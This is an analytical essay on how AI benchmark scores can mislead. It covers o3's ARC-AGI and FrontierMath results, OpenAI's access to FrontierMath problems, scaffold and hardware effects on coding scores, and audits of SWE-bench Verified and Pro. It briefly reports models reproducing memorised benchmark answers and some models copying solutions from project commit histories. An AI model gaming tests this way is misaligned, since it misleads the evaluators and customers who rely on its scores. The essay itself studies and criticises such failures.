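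For ARC-AGI-1, most of the evidence comes from what OpenAI told the testers. The company confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model could handle images, which the preview could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. When the FrontierMath results came out, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, similarly said in public that the company had made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

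OpenAI also told the testers that the released model didn't offer the preview's level of computing. Raising the number of attempts per puzzle from 6 to 1,024 took about 172 times as much computing and added 12 points to the preview's score. Token counts from the ARC Prize tests average about 56,000 per attempt on both budgets, so the larger budget allowed more attempts of the same length. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system searched for its answers. At late-2025 prices, ARC Prize put the cost per puzzle at $26 on the smaller budget and $4,560 on the larger, compared with about $5 for a person.

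The released model was never tested under comparable conditions. At its highest reasoning effort, it often timed out or failed to respond, and ARC Prize got answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. About 30 of those were correct, so the score would be 82% if the missing answers were ignored and 30% if they were counted as wrong. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the easier puzzles tended to come back first, which makes 82% far too high. Missing answers mattered less at medium effort, where the model returned 93 answers and seven more correct ones would only have raised its score from 53% to 60%.

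The two models also differed in their training. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. (ARC Prize's 2025 account has "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which would be more data, but the earlier wording is more specific and probably accurate.) The test puzzles were separate and unpublished, so the preview can't have memorised their answers from that training set, but practice on the format could still have helped it a great deal. When ARC Prize published the December scores, it had not tested a version without that training, and OpenAI had shared no further details. OpenAI said the released model had no direct training on the puzzles, though its training data probably included some of them from the web.

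The FrontierMath gap is harder to explain because OpenAI ran the first test without Epoch's involvement. The methodology notes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* list three possible explanations: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, it may have allowed more computing, or the result may reflect a different set of problems. OpenAI's figure came from the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, and Epoch's came from 290 in a later version.

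The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 10% means the released model solved about 29 of the 290 problems. Even if the later collection kept all 180 original problems, and these included all 29 that the model solved, it would have scored only 16% on OpenAI's set. Epoch had also moved ten problems into a public sample by the time of the later collection. If those ten all came from the original set and the model could solve them all, its score would be 22%. These assumptions are very generous, and the result is still below 25.2%.

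A difference in token budgets is a more plausible explanation. Epoch lets a model reason, run Python code and submit an answer within a limit on total tokens. In November 2025 it raised that limit tenfold, to a million per problem, because models were increasingly running out. In April 2025, o3 therefore presumably had about 100,000 tokens per problem. On ARC-AGI-1, the preview had used over 300,000 per puzzle on its smaller budget and 57 million on its larger one. If OpenAI allowed anywhere near that many for the mathematics problems, the two testers were measuring quite different things. But OpenAI's budget for that run isn't on record, so this remains an inference.

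### OpenAI's access to the problems

Some critics suspected a worse explanation, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and could see the statements and solutions of all but a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

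A company with the solutions could train a model on them or, less obviously, try several versions of a model and announce the one that did best on these problems. Epoch first replied, in the discussion thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material and that there was a holdout set OpenAI hadn't seen. The second claim was wrong or at least premature, since Epoch later said the set was still being finalised. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that even the finished set would not be a proper holdout if OpenAI owned and could read the problem statements. He wanted a test on problems that no one at OpenAI had seen. His objection is fair, because a company with the statements can hire mathematicians to solve them or write similar problems for practice.

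So nobody could use the holdout set to verify the 25% score when OpenAI announced it. The scores are still some evidence against the crudest form of cheating, memorizing the solutions. A model that had memorized them should have scored much higher than 25%, and the released o3 should have scored higher than 10% on a collection whose solutions OpenAI mostly had. Neither score rules out subtler help, such as choosing between versions of the model.

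Later models allow a more direct check. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, and the solutions to 237. Tier 4 is a later set of exceptionally hard problems. There OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20 entirely, which answers Romer's objection for that tier. GPT-5.4 Pro scored as follows:

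| Part of FrontierMath | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

If access had helped, the model should have done better on the accessible problems in both rows. It did better in Tiers 1–3 but much worse in Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant.

That is reassuring, but the samples are small. In Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the accessible ones, so the check could have missed a substantial advantage from access. The Tier 4 result compares 7 solved problems with 11. Under an exact test, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and the held-out problems may just have been easier. The check also tested GPT-5.4 Pro, so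 it can't show how OpenAI obtained a score with a different model more than a year earlier.

Keeping a problem secret doesn't guarantee that it is new, either. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

All these scores come from the first version of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI has since addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The 25% and 10% scores are therefore best read as a record of a disagreement in 2025, not as precise measures of o3's mathematical ability.

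### Whether o3 was typical

Epoch compared eight models' self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own and found no significant difference for any of them, which suggests that gaps like o3's are unusual. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but the average excess was only 0.7 points, and the largest was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. One of the published scores, for Mistral Large, came from an outside evaluator whose result the company had endorsed.

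Epoch AI's test is lenient because it compares each gap with a standard error of 2 to 3 points. Most of that error is data noise, which doesn't apply when both parties use the same questions. If a developer also averaged many runs, a gap of 2 or 3 points could reflect a real difference in procedure that the test would miss, though it would still detect a gap of 15 points.

The comparison also covers only one model per developer. GPT-5 represents OpenAI, so o3 is absent, although OpenAI announced a GPQA Diamond score of 87.7% for it in December 2024, which Simon Willison recorded in his live notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a 10-point gap, is also absent. GPQA Diamond uses no scaffold, so two testers have far fewer ways to run it differently. The eight results are good evidence that developers rarely exaggerate on a simple test of a model that outsiders can also run, but they provide little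 evidence about a preview model tested on a large budget.

Meta also faced questions in 2025 about scores from an unreleased version of Llama 4, and the practice hasn't disappeared. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) followed the changes to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The page first listed the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test as 5.5%, then as 11.5%. OpenAI said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and that it was looking into restoring the lower one. The page carried a disclaimer that each score was the maximum at any level of effort.

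### ARC-AGI in late 2026

Newer systems have overtaken o3's scores on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2025 competition, which tests purpose-built systems offline on a private set of puzzles, the winner scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), and three other teams passed 85%. Such systems no longer need large budgets. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors and twelve hours of computing.

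The disagreement over test conditions now concerns ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on the same unpublished games, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. (ARC Prize uses the term "harness" for both, although managing a model's memory is a scaffold's job.) In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly under the official conditions, OpenAI had already argued that conditions affect scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

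ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the only like-for-like comparison between companies, and argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. That's reasonable for a ranking, but the Provider Adapter is better evidence of whether Astra can solve the games at all. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level, including none, and the runs cost less. Under the Standard harness it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, so those scores largely measure how well the model performs after losing its earlier reasoning.

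Forlini reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave the near-perfect score as 98.6%, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives it as 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both figures, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the best result from any setting.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it by December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness with 81.2%. A milestone of 85% on ARC-AGI-3 has therefore been reached with the adapter but not without it. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score. Its budget rule is less clear, because the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limit the display to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but the cheapest GPT-6 Astra run cost over $17,000.

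## One coding model under different agent software

Managing the model's memory made a big difference on ARC-AGI-3. In a coding test, the scaffold does other jobs as well, and these can also change the score.

### What a scaffold does

A language model takes in and produces text, but it can't open a file or run a program by itself, and it retains nothing between replies except what the scaffold puts back into its prompt. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that the scaffold, which it calls the "harness", runs. The scaffold builds a prompt from the task description, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies, and the scaffold's code checks whether the reply is a final answer, a request for a tool or garbled text. If the reply requests part of a file or a test run, the scaffold carries out the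 request and adds the output to the next prompt.

Scaffolds differ at every step. For example, one may show the model a whole file while another shows only a short section of it. Mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold in the default ranking on SWE-bench's website, gives every model little more than a command line, while commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come with many specialised tools and long instructions. More tools don't always help. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

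Some scaffolds make the model test its repair before submitting it. This helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one, which would have run the tests anyway.

Long sessions exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the scaffold has to shorten the history, usually by replacing it with a summary. OpenAI warns that each summary can omit why a fix failed, and a model without that information may try the same fix again. With GPT-6 Astra, the company introduced an experimental feature in Codex that lets the model keep notes and search the earlier text.

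The scaffold also controls when an attempt ends, so scores depend partly on how a benchmark treats unfinished attempts. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 original programming tasks from Datacurve, running out of time or space in the context window counts as a failure. Epoch AI notes that the scoring excludes errors by the company hosting the model.

### A failed attempt, a successful one and the computer underneath

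The Terminal-Bench task bn-fit-modify requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that some models start by installing the usual Python data-analysis packages through the scaffold. This approach works if the container (the isolated environment in which the agent works) has enough memory. Otherwise, the container runs out of memory during the installation, and the attempt ends before the model has written any of its solution.

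The first attempt scores 0 and the second scores 1, although the model made the same decision in both. The first might have succeeded under a scaffold that restarted the container and reported the cause of the crash, because the model could then have tried a solution that needs less memory and uses only Python's standard library. Some models choose that solution from the start, so a tight memory limit favours them.

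Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold on all of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed a container as soon as it exceeded the memory or processor allowance recommended for the task, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, a statistically significant difference.

As the resource limit rose from the strict setting to three times the recommended allowance, crashes fell from 5.8% of attempts to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance could explain because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would leave more than 2 points of the increase. Those came from agents using memory-intensive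 methods, so the extra resources had made the test easier.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and raising the memory to five times the baseline added 1.5 points. The company found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but didn't test other companies' models rigorously. Its engineers also noticed, without measuring it formally, that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers were busier at some hours.

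Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points until the set-ups are known to match. That threshold seems about right for ordinary differences between testers, since the full 6-point gap appeared only between the most extreme set-ups. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which should make such disagreements rarer there.

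Independent testers also drop tasks that won't run on their machines, as OpenAI did when it used only 477 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch leaves out 16, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. If the missing tasks count as failures, a model that solves 75% of 477 tasks has solved just under 72% of the full set.

### How far the scaffold moves a score

Changing the scaffold usually has a larger effect than changing the computer. Each comparison below holds the model fixed. Most of the models are from 2025 and no longer lead, but the size of the differences is still informative.

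| Benchmark | Model | Change of scaffold | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | Several compared | Up to 11 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | Several compared | Up to 15 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent to xAI's own | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | SEAL to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL Generalist to SWE-agent | 34% to 68% |
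| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 (medium effort) | HAL Generalist to SWE-agent | 12% to 46% |
| DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.7 (medium effort) | Cursor CLI to Opencode | 32% to 40% |

Epoch AI reported the first two results and concluded that the choice of agent software affects the score more than any other choice in the set-up. Zhang and colleagues collected the next four from public leaderboards and company reports. The last comes from Artificial Analysis' *Cursor CLIとOpencode*, a comparison of two coding agents. Opencode also used a third more tokens per task than Cursor CLI (7.6 million against 5.7 million), so part of its advantage may come from doing more work.

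The Claude Opus 4.5 result is the clearest example of conflicting milestone verdicts. SWE-Bench Pro consists of longer and harder repairs than SWE-bench Verified, and SEAL is the standard scaffold for comparing models on it. At a threshold of 50%, the model fails with SEAL and passes with Claude Code. (OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so neither figure is a clean measure of ability.)

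The 34-point differences come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that runs the same models in several scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues report an even larger difference on HAL, nearly 48 points, for OpenAI's o4-mini. These effects are real but extreme. *SWE-bench Verified Mini* has only 50 tasks, so the standard error of a single score can reach 7 points, though a 34-point difference is still far larger than chance would explain. SWE-agent was also designed for repairing code, while HAL Generalist has to handle many kinds of task. HAL Generalist's poor fit halved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and quartered GPT-5's, but Claude led by 22 points in both scaffolds.

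On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the order did change. Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, lists these scores, with margins of error between 2.5 and 2.8 points:

| Model | Terminus 2, a standard scaffold | The developer's own product |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 65.8% (Gemini CLI) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 68.9% (Claude Code) |

Gemini leads by almost 8 points in the standard scaffold but trails by 3 when each model runs in its own company's product. The 3-point gap could be chance, but the shift between the two setups is too large for that. The shift also goes against the natural assumption that a model scores highest in its own company's scaffold. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly the same in both scaffolds, 65.6% and 65.8%.

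Zhang and colleagues propose a way to separate these influences. If $B(M,H)$ is the score of model $M$ in scaffold $H$, then across a grid of models and scaffolds

$$\operatorname{Var}(B) = \operatorname{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H B\big] + \operatorname{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M B\big] + \text{interaction}.$$

The first term measures how much the models differ after averaging over scaffolds, and the second measures how much the scaffolds differ after averaging over models. The remaining variance is the interaction, the tendency of particular scaffolds to suit particular models. In the four Terminal-Bench scores above, the models' averages differ by only 2.4 points and the scaffolds' by 2.7, while the interaction accounts for about 70% of the variance. Four scores are too few for a general estimate, but with an interaction this large, nobody can correct for a scaffold by adding or subtracting a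 fixed number of points.

The paper's larger thesis is that, among comparable leading models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. One piece of evidence is that the six leading models on SWE-Bench Pro spanned 4.9 points in the SEAL scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone moved by 9.5 points between SEAL and Claude Code. This comparison somewhat favors the thesis, because models selected from the top of a ranking have similar scores, and a wider range of models would have spanned far more than 4.9 points. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that the choice of scaffold can easily matter more than the gap between first and sixth place, which is enough to make it harder to judge whether a model has reached a milestone.

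### Four releases in one week

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models in the first days of September 2026, with Meta's arriving on 2 September (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the companies' published scores on DeepSWE: 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic was far behind.

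The top three scores are too close to rank. They span 1.7 points, or about two tasks out of 113. Under Wang's model of chance variation, two models equally good at these tasks would typically differ by about 2 points, even if each score averaged four runs. Chance variation of that size does not explain Fable 5.1's larger deficit.

DeepSWE should be a relatively fair comparison, because its public leaderboard runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. Meta used the same scaffold at the highest reasoning effort, according to the developer site Tenten, but the leaderboard had not confirmed the result at launch. Customers also could not use that effort setting, because Meta was holding it back for further safety tests, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*.

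The companies also used different versions of Terminal-Bench. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page gives results for version 2.1, on which Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 88.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 86.7%. OpenAI's launch page gives results for version 4.0, on which Opus 5 scored 52.6% and Sol scored 37.3%. Muse's tie with Sol on version 2.1 is therefore weak evidence of how Muse would do on version 4.0.

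Among the new models on version 4.0, OpenAI's Astra scored 57.9% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic also reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safety settings, as TechSpot noted. Which company led therefore depended on Anthropic's safety settings. On a third coding test, FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to write clean code and avoid unnecessary test files. The company says it didn't optimise them for the test, and they resemble what Codex users get, but it published no score without them.

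Marie's main complaint is that each company's comparison table looked like a single experiment but combined scores from different ones. Google took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard, and OpenAI's first table repeated a row of Terminal-Bench scores from Anthropic's table. Quoting a published score is reasonable when the set-ups match, but a new model may be tested with the latest scaffold and the highest effort setting, then compared with older results for its rivals. The set-ups clearly didn't match on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, where Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's.

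Independent tests produced a different ranking from DeepSWE's. In launch week, Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.1 first on its Coding Agent Index, which combines several coding benchmarks. Astra scored 67, about level with Muse Spark 1.3, according to the excerpt published by OODA Loop. Fable 5.1 also led the company's broader Intelligence Index, with 66 to Astra's 61, and Willison recorded that Astra trailed Muse Spark 1.3 at maximum effort. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on both indices.

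A revision of the Intelligence Index probably explains much of the change there. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave both leaders 53 and Muse Spark 1.3 48. The revision updated Terminal-Bench to version 4.0 and added a private version of AutomationBench. It also changed the scaffold for Terminal-Bench from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent, according to the newsletter The Code. Because the tasks and the scaffold changed together, the published scores can't show how much each contributed.

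Meta led on DeepSWE but not in the independent rankings, where Fable 5.1, last of the four on DeepSWE, came first or joint first. This doesn't prove that any company misreported its DeepSWE score, because the indices also test other tasks and nobody reran the original comparison. An outside result on the same benchmark can agree closely with the developer's. Opus 5, for example, scored 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science in Anthropic's set-up and 30.0% on the public leaderboard, according to Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications.

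### Standard scaffolds and the best available ones

A test of whether one model codes better than another should run both in the same scaffold with the same budget. Otherwise, one model may win because its scaffold is better. A small open scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent also makes the test easier to repeat. Epoch AI points out that some commercial agents adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an outside tester can't control.

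Even a shared scaffold can favor one model. Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.7 when both ran in Terminus 2, but not when each ran in its developer's product. A claim that one model is better is much stronger if it holds in several scaffolds, which is why Zhang and colleagues accept either a fixed scaffold, with the result limited to that scaffold, or a grid that varies both model and scaffold. They also want testers to always disclose the scaffold.

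Tests of what AI can do at all should use the best available scaffold. Customers use products like Claude Code, and a score from a bare command line may understate what those products can do. If Claude Opus 4.5 solves 55.4% of SWE-Bench Pro in Claude Code, then an AI system has passed 50% on that benchmark, whatever the model scores in SEAL. The announcement should name both the model and the scaffold, because they reached the milestone together.

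Epoch AI warns that developers may keep adjusting a scaffold until the benchmark score rises. The gain may not carry over to other work. Zhang and colleagues report that automatic scaffold tuning raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Such a result is better evidence for a milestone if the developer then freezes the scaffold and repeats the test on new tasks.

Here too, showing that models have improved requires running them in the same agent software. If last year's model ran in mini-SWE-agent and this year's runs in Claude Code, the difference in their scores also reflects a year of work on the software.

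The hardest claim to support is that no model can yet do something. Failure in a standard scaffold is poor evidence for it, because better scaffolds have often raised scores by 10 points or more. The tester would have to try several strong scaffolds with generous budgets and adequate memory, and a better scaffold could still overturn the conclusion later.

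## The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Even in the best available scaffold, a coding agent will fail a task if the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to reduce that problem, and developers soon began quoting their scores on it when launching models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because many of the tests were faulty and models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, but retracted the recommendation in July.

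### How hidden tests grade a patch

Each task in SWE-bench comes from a pull request, a proposed code change, that was accepted into one of 12 popular Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the benchmark includes only pull requests that fixed a reported issue and changed the project's tests.

The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the human fix (the "gold patch") or the tests. The harness applies the model's patch, then runs the tests that failed on the old code and the tests that already passed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the patch succeeds only if every test passes, so a patch that fails one test out of twenty scores 0, the same as no patch.

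The weak point is the tests for the fix itself. A programmer usually wrote them alongside the gold patch to check that particular code, so they may not be valid for a different solution to the same issue.

To build Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. The reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of those 500 within an hour. Nearly half of them come from one project, the web framework Django.

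### The audit of Verified

In the six months to early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The review found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. In another 26, they checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention, and the other 7 had various other flaws.

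The task pylint-4551 has the first kind of flaw. Its issue concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Pyreverse ignored Python's type hints, so if a programmer had declared that `a` was a string, the diagram didn't show it. A model could fix this in several ways. The gold patch adds a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name. If the model's patch has no function with that name, Python stops with an import error before running any of the file's tests, and the model's patch scores 0 even if it corrects the diagram.

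The second kind appears in sympy-18199. The original pull request fixed three issues in one mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. Models often fixed the issue they were given and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. Later scores suggest that this was too strong. The audit also had no comparison group of tasks that o3 solved reliably, so it is unclear how often the engineers would have found similar faults in those.

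### Evidence of contamination

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In django-14725, for example, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, about as much as the top score had gained in the previous six months.

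OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had access to the gold patch and the tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models being questioned reproduced details of some tasks.

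The most convincing published example is Gemini's. Given only the task number django-11099, the model produced the substance of the issue and the corrected search pattern from the gold patch. Claude's example is weaker than it looks. Opus 4.5 recited a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, but the gold patch deleted those lines, so they were in the old code that every model can read at the start of the task. Reciting them shows only that Claude had seen Astropy before.

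A model can also be exposed to the answers without seeing the benchmark itself. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and the fixes have been part of the public projects ever since, so a model trained on a recent version of Django has already seen many of the answers. The probe is good evidence that this exposure is widespread, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to scores, because OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized.

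### The audit of Pro

The public set of SWE-Bench Pro contains 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also switched its public dashboard to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. When OpenAI ran its memory probe on Pro in February, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch.

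The top score on Pro's public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited Pro as well. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents ran the tests and studied the failures, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

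The two reviews weren't fully independent, because the engineers could read the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion on their own. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any flaws the filter missed in those tasks remain.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the audit the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Sol scored 64.6% on Pro, far behind the 80% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Outsiders can't easily check the audit because OpenAI released no verdicts on individual tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points this out and argues that every leaderboard should come with such records. But Artificial Analysis also had doubts about Pro, and had already dropped it from its rankings after finding that some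 models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Scores above the ceiling

If a fully capable model fails every flawed task and solves all the others, the share of flawed tasks determines the ceiling. OpenAI audited 27.6% of Verified and found flaws in 59.4% of that subset:

$$0.276 \times 0.594 \approx 0.164$$

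About 16% of the benchmark is therefore flawed, which suggests a ceiling near 84%. For Pro, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 73% based on the agents' review, 66% based on the engineers' review, and about 70% based on OpenAI's overall estimate.

Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, had put the error rate of Verified at only 5% to 10%. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 to be invalid. Extending that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave about 6% of the benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. Brand and Denain meant to be strict, yet they rejected 35% of the tasks they inspected, while OpenAI's engineers rejected 59% of a larger and probably easier group. The difference therefore seems to come mostly from what the reviewers counted as a flaw, or how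 hard they looked for one.

Models have since passed all of these ceilings:

| Benchmark and reviewers | Flawed tasks | Implied ceiling | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Brand and Denain | 5–10% | 90–95% | 97.0% |
| Verified, OpenAI | 16.4% | 83.6% | 97.0% |
| Pro, OpenAI's agents | 27.4% | 72.6% | 89.9% |
| Pro, OpenAI's engineers | 34.1% | 65.9% | 89.9% |

The 97.0% score comes from Vals AI, which ran Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored above 96% in the same scaffold, and Vals AI has archived SWE-bench Verified as saturated. Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed.

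On SWE-Bench Pro, the 80.3% that OpenAI mentioned matches the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a table compiled by R&D World (2026), and it corresponds to about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks to be unbroken, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56 broken tasks.

A model can pass a flawed task by remembering the answer, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with `edit_only`, or by guessing the missing detail. The test file for pylint-4551 imports `get_annotation` together with `get_visibility`, so a model that imitates the style of the surrounding code has a fair chance of guessing the right name. More capable models probably guess better, so guessing is partly a real skill, but it is an odd one for a benchmark to measure.

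Weak tests also raise scores, because they let incomplete work pass. OpenAI counted tasks with weak tests as broken too, but they don't lower the ceiling. On Pro, weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Removing these tasks from the count of flawed tasks raises the two ceilings to 76.7% and 75.3%, both still below 80.3%. The two reviews then nearly agree, so much of their original disagreement was about tasks that are too easy to pass.

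The audits can't fix the ceiling exactly, because a flawed task is seldom impossible. If $f$ is the share of tasks that are unfair to correct solutions and $q$ is the chance that a fully capable model passes one of them anyway, then

$$\text{ceiling} = (1 - f) + f q.$$

The simple calculation sets $q$ to zero. On Verified, Opus 5 must have passed at least 82% of the flawed tasks to reach 97%. It is unknown how much of that came from memory, and finding out would require both a score and OpenAI's verdict for each task.

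Even with no credit for the 82 flawed tasks, Opus 5 solved at least 403 of the remaining 418, which is 80.6% of the whole benchmark. It therefore passes an 80% threshold on Verified despite the flaws that OpenAI found, though memorization could have helped it on the sound tasks as well. Whether it passes a 90% threshold depends on whether successes on flawed tasks should count.

### Maintainers as graders

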